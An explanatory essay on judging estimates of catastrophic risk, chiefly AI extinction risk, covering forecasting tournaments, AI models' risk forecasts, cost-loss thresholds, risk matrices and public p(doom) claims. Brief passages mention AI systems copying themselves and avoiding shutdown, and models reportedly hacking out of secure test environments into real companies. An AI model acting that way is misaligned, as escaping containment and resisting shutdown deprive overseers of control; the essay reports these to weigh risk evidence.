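Reciprocal scoring seems to make people try harder on short-range questions, but it can't correct a bias that the whole target group shares. A participant would earn the most by predicting the superforecasters' figure, even if all of them inflated the probability of horrible events or all of them dismissed such events as science fiction.

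In the tournament, people who were good at predicting others gave lower risk estimates. The table shows the medians for extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

If those who are better at predicting people are also better at predicting events, the low estimates deserve more weight. But five experts is a very small sample. Superforecasters also scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

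*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggests another explanation. It found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Anyone who assumes others share her views will score badly if her views are unusual, whether or not they are correct. This can explain why very worried people did poorly, but not why the best superforecasters gave estimates well below their own group's median.

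The same paper found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. Dread could have the same effect, because it too could distort forecasts more easily when nobody can check them. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

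### Bringing the two sides together

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a Forecasting Research Institute project. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence of how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

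Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. The small change in the sceptics' median after 80 hours also suggests that thinking about a catastrophe in detail doesn't always make it seem much more likely.

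The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would settle their disagreement. One of the best was METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Even so, the participants expected the answer to one of the strongest questions to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

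Most of the disagreement was about what happens later. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

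The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These forecasts were close partly because the question covered large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But sceptics who give a 30% chance of disaster are taking the possibility seriously, and many of them considered even their low figures for this century worryingly high. Fear may have influenced either group, but their disagreement about when disaster might happen explains much of the gap between their forecasts for this century.

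### What short-range accuracy can tell us

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate and that both groups easily beat the public.

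Both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

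Superforecasters' worse record on AI progress is a reason to suspect that they underestimate AI risk too. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much underestimating progress might lower their risk estimates. Participants estimated the risk on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour, or bring about an equally profound change, would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, but the experts' was still six times as high.

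The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the long-term risks were all close to zero, so these results give no reason to trust either the worried forecasters or the calm ones more. Better data of the same kind might not help much, because predicting next year's benchmark scores takes different knowledge from judging whether people could regain control of a hostile AI.

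Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change. The formula did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a formula would score very well on questions about catastrophes every year until one occurred. A long record of correctly predicting no catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% danger from a 0.01% one.

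### Asking AI models instead

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses four models that score highly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and gives probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

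The table compares the first results with human forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, Wave 9, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

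For 2050, the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two must therefore both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the other three.

The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. But models that forecast ordinary questions well may not forecast catastrophes well. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions. The Outlook relies on such questions to estimate how faster AI progress would affect the risk. When each model assumed a high score for the best AI system six months later, the probability it gave for a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

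Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the models still underestimate the pace of progress, their forecasts of catastrophe may be too low, even if they exaggerate how dangerous a given level of ability would be.

The models' figures are very close to those the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. This may be a coincidence, but the models were trained on human writing and search the web before they answer, so they may have drawn on those forecasts. Four models that use the same sources don't provide four independent estimates. If the severity of the catastrophe inflated the experts' estimates, the models could repeat the inflated numbers without any feeling of dread.

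Nothing the institute has published about the Outlook shows that the models are free of a severity effect. At every date, they give a catastrophe from any cause a higher probability than one from AI, so their forecasts are consistent in that respect, but the forecasts could all still be too high.

The form of a question probably affects a model's answer too, as it affected the graduates'. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which compares several ways of asking language models for probabilities, cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues. They found that when models state how confident they are, they mostly choose figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The models were better calibrated when they had to list several possible answers with a probability for each. These findings don't involve severity, but they show that a model's stated number isn't a direct reading of a fixed internal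 belief.

The effect of severity on probability estimates would be easier to test in models than in people. A researcher could describe the orchard in words, with the same uncertain evidence about how many trees are bad, and vary only whether the apples are poisonous or sour. The same model could answer each version hundreds of times in separate sessions, with no memory of the other version. The researcher could also use true rates of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, far below those in the original experiments, to find out whether severity adds a fixed amount to a model's estimate or multiplies it.

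## Combining probability and severity in a decision

Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, passes the orchard test and gives the same probability whether the apples are poisonous or merely sour. The farmer should still be much quicker to fence off the poisonous trees. Severity should affect his decision because it determines how small a chance is worth acting on.

### The threshold for acting

Meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a person who will lose L if bad weather arrives, and who can prevent the loss by paying C in advance. If she pays, she is out by C whatever the weather does. If she doesn't, she loses L with probability p, which averages p × L. She should therefore pay when p × L is greater than C, or

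p > C/L

The ratio C/L is her threshold. The table applies it to a precaution that costs $10 million and an event with a 2% probability.

| Loss if the event happens | Threshold (C/L) | Probability | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 2% | No |
| $1 billion | 1% | 2% | Yes |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | 2% | Yes |

The loss grows a thousandfold from the first row to the last, which lowers the threshold a thousandfold and leaves the probability alone.

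Few precautions remove the whole loss. If one removes only a fraction f, the threshold rises to C/(f × L), so a $10 million precaution that halves a $1 billion loss is worth taking only if the probability is above 2%. The cost and the loss must also be in the same unit, so if the loss includes human suffering, as Palmer and Richardson allow, somebody has to put a number on it. If the loss is astronomically large, the threshold falls almost to zero, and this weakness is the basis of Pascal's mugging.

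### Counting severity twice

Suppose the money needed to remove the million-death hazard could instead save 5,000 people from malaria. Then C is 5,000 deaths, L is a million deaths, and the threshold is 0.5%. The evidence supports a probability of 0.1%, or 1,000 expected deaths, so the money should go to fighting malaria. An assessor who writes 2% because the outcome is terrible will calculate 20,000 expected deaths and spend the money on the hazard. On average, her choice will lead to 4,000 more deaths than spending the money on malaria would.

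The threshold was as low as 0.5% only because a million people might die. If the hazard threatened 10,000 people, the threshold would be 50%. The assessor counted severity twice, once to lower the threshold and again to raise the probability above it.

Underestimating the probability can do just as much harm. If the same money would save only 500 people from malaria, the threshold is 0.05%, and a 0.1% chance of a million deaths is above it. Someone who finds a million deaths too far-fetched and writes 0.01% will spend the money on malaria and leave the hazard in place, and on average 500 more people will die as a result.

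### When decisions ignore probability

Other people have a reasonable idea of the probability but barely use it. Sunstein bases his account of probability neglect partly on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 as a penalty, or a chance of a painful but not dangerous electric shock. When the probability rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 to $18, but the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

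Sunstein's own experiment gave a less clear result. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

| Description of the cancer | Average payment, risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Average payment, risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
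| Plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |

The payments rose less for the gruesome cancer, as he had predicted, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. Neither group came close to paying ten times as much for a risk ten times as large, but the form made that almost impossible. Its highest option was "$800 or more", so nearly everyone would have had to tick it for the average to rise from $71 to $710.

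A companion experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee failed to replicate. In the original group of 40 people, 70% preferred a 1% chance of a kiss from a film star to a 1% chance of $50, but only 35% preferred the kiss when both were certain. When researchers repeated the experiment with more than 7,000 people, the figures were 47% and 51%, a tiny difference in the opposite direction. The failed replication doesn't refute the finding about shocks, because it tested a pleasant outcome, but it is a reason not to rely on the original paper alone.

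Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, offer some independent support. They first asked 23 people how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia and depression. Each person then made two matching sets of choices. Someone who valued avoiding insomnia at $18 and depression at $50 might choose between a drug with a 15% chance of insomnia and one with a 5% chance of depression, and later between a 15% chance of losing $18 and a 5% chance of losing $50. Probabilities influenced the drug choices less than the money choices, although the monetary losses matched each person's own valuations of the side effects. The sample was small, and insomnia is far less severe than a catastrophe.

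Besides emotion, difficulty judging small probabilities can cause probability neglect. Sunstein describes research by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks, and few people know from experience whether 1 in 100,000 is a high risk. The same difficulty can make people ignore a risk altogether. In another study, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when they read that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That chance adds up to 1% over 40,000 trips.

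#### Terrorism budgets and blame

In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget for preventing terrorist attacks. Of these, 55% chose balancing the likelihood and severity of attacks, and only 1% chose preventing the attacks for which the public would most blame the department.

People who rated particular attacks didn't follow that principle. In one study, 115 adults saw 12 scenarios, from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion in a city. Separate groups rated each attack's budget priority, its severity, its likelihood, or how much they would blame the government for failing to stop it. Budget priority had a correlation of 0.94 with severity and 0.79 with blame. Its correlation with likelihood was −0.41, which was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that attacks rated more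 likely got higher budget priority.

A high correlation between priorities and severity doesn't by itself prove that people neglect likelihood. The nuclear explosion would do thousands of times as much damage as some of the other attacks, so if the likelihoods differed only by a factor of ten, a budget based strictly on expected loss would also follow severity closely. McGraw and colleagues checked whether likelihood and severity together predicted priorities better than severity alone and found little sign that they did, but twelve attacks rated on seven-point scales are too little data to settle the question.

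Two other results strengthen the case for neglect. In a survey of 293 members of a professional society for decision analysts, who often weigh probabilities against consequences for a living, average budget priorities across 14 attacks correlated 0.89 with blame and 0.10 with likelihood. When members of the public were shown a ranking of the attacks by likelihood, supposedly made by experts, the correlation between likelihood and budget priority rose from about zero to 0.67. The ranking would have made less difference if likelihood had already guided people's priorities.

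The ranking did not affect blame. A politician who spends money on the most likely attacks and then suffers an unlikely one can't expect much credit for judging the odds correctly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the habit of judging decisions by their outcomes in 692 people, who rated the same medical decision as better when it turned out well. An official may therefore weigh damage to her own career as well as harm to the public, and the damage to her career depends heavily on how shocking the attack is. McGraw and colleagues surveyed people's opinions and didn't examine real budgets or officials, so their work shows that this incentive exists but not how often officials act on it.

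### The case for caution

In November 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda to obtain a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response, though not in its analysis.

Taken at his word, Cheney did not mistake severity for probability. He left the estimate at 1% and lowered the threshold for action, which is the right way to account for severity. For many responses, a 1% threshold is too high. If a nuclear attack would cost $1 trillion, a $1 billion intelligence operation that would prevent it is worth funding when the probability of an attack is above 0.1%.

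Treating a 1% chance of attack "as a certainty" justifies spending up to a hundred times too much to prevent it. If the attack were certain, even a $500 billion war would be worth fighting to prevent it, but at a probability of 1%, the most that anyone should pay is $10 billion. Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, accepts that precaution can be a sensible kind of insurance, but objects that acting and not acting both carry risks. If the war had a 1% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, the doctrine would both require the war and forbid it.

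#### Building a margin into the estimate

Some engineers put the caution into the estimate itself. Norstrøm (1996), in *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis*, points out that a failure rate of zero amounts to a statement that there is no danger, and that the usual way of grading estimates permits it. If the true rate is θ and the estimate is a, the usual penalty is (θ − a)². Norstrøm divides this by the estimate:

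(θ − a)² / a

As the estimate approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. The estimate with the lowest expected penalty is no longer the mean of the plausible rates, but

mean × √(1 + variance/mean²)

which is always higher unless the rate is known exactly. Norstrøm applied the formula to an offshore pump, for which the data gave a mean of about 0.45 failures a year. The precautionary estimate was 0.60, an increase of a third. The margin was that large because the data were so sparse. With evidence equivalent to ten failures, it would have been about 5%.

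This formula makes the adjustment for asymmetric loss explicit, so anyone can check its size and undo it. The danger is that someone will mistake 0.60 for the expected failure rate and multiply it by the cost of a failure. Margins also compound. If five engineers each raise one factor in a calculation by a third as a precaution, the product is more than four times too high. It is safer to report the 0.45 with its range of uncertainty and add a margin once, when someone decides how much protection to buy.

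#### Taleb and Tetlock on false alarms

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, makes a more radical case for caution. In pandemics and wars, a single event can do more damage than all the others on record combined, so past averages are a poor guide and a small mistake about a rare event can be ruinous. A society that has been destroyed also cannot make up its losses later. Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one such disaster, and in 2022 he and two colleagues dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for this purpose.

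Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that Taleb had confused the job of forecasters, who try to tell real threats from harmless cases, with that of policymakers, who decide how many false alarms to tolerate. The table gives their rough illustration. Its last two columns show the percentage of harmless cases that would set off an alarm.

| Real threats caught | False alarms with superforecasters | False alarms with ordinary forecasters |
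|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Better forecasters reduce the false alarms in every row, but they can't say which row to choose. Taleb prefers the bottom one.

Whether he is right depends on how much harm disasters and false alarms do, and on how common the threat is. Suppose a threat is real in one year out of 1,000, and a government with superforecasters moves from the top row to the bottom one. Over 1,000 years, it will have about 740 more false alarms and catch about half a disaster more on average, or roughly 1,500 extra false alarms for every extra disaster caught. The move is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than 1,500 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a threat that is real only once in 100,000 years, the disaster would have to be about 150,000 times as harmful.

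This supports Tetlock and colleagues' main objection, that nobody can decide when to raise an alarm without at least a tacit idea of the probability. Taleb excludes "frivolous" claims about risk, and they ask how he can recognise those without judging some too unlikely to consider. He limits his precautions to processes that can spread and multiply, which rules out many scares but doesn't rank the ones that remain.

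Taleb's doubts about the forecasters are harder to answer. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their tournaments used questions with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, that nobody had tested their methods on much rarer events, and that any advantage probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer. But they also ask what a president would have done in late 2019 if briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A precaution costing a twentieth of the pandemic's damage is worth taking if the probability is above 5%, so the rise to 10% would have justified it.

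### Who decides when the evidence is strong enough?

Scientists may have to consider severity even if policymakers set the threshold. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, a scientist should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

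In Rudner's argument, as in the C/L rule, severity determines how small the chance of a mistake must be before someone acts, but it doesn't make the drug any more likely to be toxic. A careless reader might still turn "we can't yet accept that this is safe" into "this is probably dangerous", and so mistake severity for probability.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people it will affect. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. If a chemist says there is a 2% chance that a solvent is contaminated, a hospital can throw it away and a paint factory can use it. If she reports only whether it is "acceptable", either the hospital may poison someone or the factory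 will throw away solvent it could have used.

Weather forecasts provide some evidence for Jeffrey's view. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in Europe in the summer of 2014. One gave a single prediction, while the other gave a probability based on many simulations. The probabilities were more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. For people with a very low or very high ratio, the single prediction was less useful than knowing only how often it rains that much, because it gave them no way to apply their own threshold.

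Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis means accepting a second hypothesis about that confidence. He seems right about that, but severity can still affect the probability earlier, when the evidence is classified. The philosopher Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer had to classify slides of rat livers, some of them borderline. If they count every doubtful slide as a tumour to be on the safe side, the final probability will be too high, even if the scientist who calculates it adds no caution herself. She can deal with this by calculating the probability twice, with the doubtful slides counted each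 way, and reporting both results.

### Reporting the two numbers separately

Many organisations instead combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The colour of each box, usually from green to red, shows how much attention a hazard deserves. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that these colours can rank hazards in the wrong order.

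Part of the problem is that the bands are wide. Suppose one band of likelihood runs from 0.1% to 1% and the next from 1% to 10%, while a single band of severity covers 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. A hazard with a 1.1% chance of killing 1,100 people is then in a higher box than one with a 0.9% chance of killing 9,000, even though the expected loss is about 12 deaths for the first hazard and 81 for the second.

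Matrices do worst when more severe hazards are less likely, which is the usual pattern with catastrophes. Cox's example puts likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and divides each scale in half. A hazard is rated low if it is in the lower half of both scales, and medium if it is in the upper half of only one. If every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every hazard rated low has a greater expected loss than every hazard rated medium, so the matrix does worse than choosing at random. For example, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium and has an expected loss of 0.09, while one with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.14.

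The UK's National Risk Register plots risks on a five-by-five matrix and describes the scenario behind each point. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version they consider plausible after excluding the most improbable ones, and then estimate its likelihood. In the 2023 edition, the pandemic scenario involved up to 840,000 deaths in the UK and had a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years. At 840,000 deaths, the expected loss is between 42,000 and 210,000 deaths, a wide range that a single coloured box would not show.

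A worst-case scenario fixes the severity before anyone judges the likelihood, which helps to keep the two separate. But a reader may take the 5% to 25% as the chance of any pandemic, including much milder ones, or take 840,000 as the number of deaths to expect from the next one. The scenario can also be too mild. The 2017 register allowed for up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, although its separate scenario for pandemic influenza was far deadlier. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. A few scenarios of different severity, each with its own probability, would inform planners better than one.

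#### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers kept probability and severity separate in early 2025, when it seemed that an asteroid, 2024 YR4, might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The table combines figures from the International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* (2026) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting the Earth |
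|---|---|
| Late January | Above 1% |
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| Late February | 0.004% |

NASA gave the asteroid's size separately, as 130 to 300 feet across. Later observations narrowed this range, and AAS Nova's *An Update on Asteroid 2024 YR4 from JWST* (2025) reports that an asteroid like it would release as much energy as 2 to 30 megatons of TNT and could cause blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. The damage an impact would do hardly changed as its probability fell sharply.

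The estimated chance of an impact rose and then fell as astronomers narrowed down where the asteroid would be on the day. At first, they could calculate only a long strip of possible positions. Suppose, to simplify, that the strip was 100 Earth-widths long and every position along it was equally likely. The chance of an impact would be 1%. New observations shortened the strip, and while the Earth was still inside it, the Earth took up a larger share. At 32 Earth-widths, the chance would be 3.1%. When the strip became short enough to miss the Earth, the chance fell almost to zero. If 3.1% was a sound estimate, there were about 31 chances in 32 that this would happen, so the fall doesn't show that the astronomers had exaggerated.

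The warning network sends out a notice when the chance of an impact passes 1%. Such a low threshold makes sense because sending a notice takes little effort and gets more telescopes observing the object. Evacuating a city would have required a much higher probability, and with almost eight years until the possible impact, there was time to wait for better data.

Astronomers also use the Torino Scale, which combines the chance of a collision and the energy it would release into a single rating from 0 to 10. According to EarthSky, 2024 YR4 reached level 3, while the asteroid Apophis reached level 4 in 2004. Apophis was rated higher because it is much larger, even though its probability of impact peaked at about 2.7%, lower than 2024 YR4's. Someone who saw only the ratings might wrongly think that Apophis had been more likely to hit.

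## Judging someone else's estimate

Anyone curious about Apophis could look up its size and its chance of hitting the Earth separately. Estimates of other catastrophes often reach the public as a number in a headline, without the calculation behind it. A reader can still ask five questions about that number.

| Question | What a bad answer means | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen, and by when? | People who quote the number may be talking about different events. | A precisely defined estimate can still be wrong. |
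| Do the reasons concern how likely the event is, or only how bad it would be? | The speaker hasn't supported the number, though good reasons may exist. | Relevant reasons can be weak. |
| Does the number fall as the threshold for harm rises? | If it rises, at least one answer is wrong. If it hardly moves, the speaker may be answering a vaguer question. | Every answer could be too high or too low. |
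| Would the same chain of events get the same number if it ended harmlessly? | Severity has probably affected the number, unless somebody wants the harm or is working to prevent it. | Other mistakes, such as overlooking a safeguard, would affect both numbers. |
| Does the number survive a change from percentages to odds? | The speaker has no settled estimate. | People can be consistently wrong. |

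The questions also apply to low estimates. Someone who dismisses a catastrophe as science fiction has given no more evidence about its likelihood than someone who calls it horrifying.

### Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic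 Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the risk from current models low.

This p(doom) is unusually well defined. It is the probability that AI will cause everyone's death by September 2036. But it doesn't specify whether a war fought with AI weapons would count, and ">10%" could mean 11% or 90%. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks was vaguer, warning of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad.

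Hubinger's definition changed as other people repeated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave the deadline as 2030, which puts ten years of risk into about four. Maxwell's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that Hubinger's figure was close to the 10% found in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, but the survey question had no deadline.

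Hubinger's number is higher than most of the forecasts described earlier, and differences in definition can't explain why. The Wave 9 experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the four AI models gave about 6%. Hubinger's number is higher even though his outcome is worse and his deadline is 14 years earlier, so he and the others evidently disagree about AI.

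His stated reason does concern likelihood, but it covers only part of what would have to happen. Suppose someone estimates a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2036, a 50% chance that its makers fail to align it, and a 35% chance that it then kills everyone. The chance of all three happening is 10.5%. The lack of an alignment plan supports the 50% figure but not the other two.

Nolan reports further evidence from Marks, who said that researchers only have methods that "nudge" AI towards better behaviour, and that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. These incidents show that AI systems can cause harm their makers did not intend, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone.

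Coxon's claim that no other human activity "poses this level of danger" is harder to assess, because "danger", like "risk", can mean probability, severity or both. Benthall separates the two by calculating risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He points out that in arguments about extinction, the exposure is every human life until the sun burns out, while the hazard is just "AI".

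Hubinger's post gives a probability for only one level of harm, so readers can't check whether his number falls as the harm gets worse. The 2022 survey shows why that check matters. Its typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Or the mention of losing control may have given respondents a story, as the earthquake did for the California flood.

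To test for a severity effect, a reader could ask Hubinger how likely it is that, by 2036, an AI will escape all human control and gain the power to kill everyone, without specifying what it does next. This is fairer than asking about an AI that gains that power but uses it only to build telescopes. He could reasonably give that scenario a different probability from extinction, because an AI's goals affect what it does. If someone answered 3% to the first question and 10% to extinction by the same route, the answers would contradict each other, and dread might be the reason. Someone who answered 30% but put extinction at one in a million would need to explain what would stop the AI.

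Nobody has published a test of whether Hubinger would give the same answer in odds. The graduates who went from 5% to 1 in 15 million had probably never considered the question before, whereas he works on it for a living. Critics have instead restated such estimates themselves. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) translates Hubinger's figure into a chance of more than 10% that AI will kill a newborn before the child starts middle school, which makes the figure more horrifying but adds no information about whether it is correct. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that this makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. If Alexander recoiled from that comparison, he might not believe his own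 number, but if only his readers recoil, that just shows they disagree with him.

### What the critics object to

The economist Tim Harford doubts that such numbers are useful. Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by defining the outcome, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting isn't a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He also argues that even an accurate forecast can be unhelpful. Planners at a mainframe computer company once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but gave little thought to whether mainframes, laptops or games consoles would provide it. Similarly, a government that correctly put the risk at 10% wouldn't know from that figure whether to guard laboratories, inspect AI models or halt their training. Harford sees more value in forecasting smaller AI disasters, which people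 can observe and which may provide evidence about larger ones.

Harford's objection doesn't settle whether Hubinger's number is right. The size of the number matters for some decisions, since a 10% risk justifies precautions that a 0.1% risk doesn't. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, seems to share Harford's doubts but still gives a number. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

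Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, thinks experts catch the fear of extinction from one another, until the number of frightened experts looks like evidence. He compares this to a prank from his student days, when he and some friends ran into a crowded computer room and shouted that a virus was loose. People pulled out cables and lost their work, and some didn't believe the pranksters when they confessed. If he is right about the experts, a hundred worried researchers may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. But he doesn't show that Hubinger formed his view this way.

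He also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that human extinction is the most extraordinary claim a technologist can make. This is sound if "extraordinary" means improbable given what we already know, but if it means terrible, he is treating severity as a reason for disbelief. His better argument is that intelligence alone isn't enough to cause extinction. An AI would also need to act in the physical world, where robots are still limited and people decide which machines it controls. This argument is about likelihood, and new evidence about robots or automated laboratories could strengthen or weaken it.

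Pinker opens his essay with a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories, infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, and sends drones after the survivors. Readers may find the plot absurd, and any story that detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. That doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because it could happen in other ways. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, had accepted in September that the dangers of AI are real but warned that doomerism may be counterproductive. That is a reason to be careful what one says in public, but it isn't evidence about whether the doomers are right.

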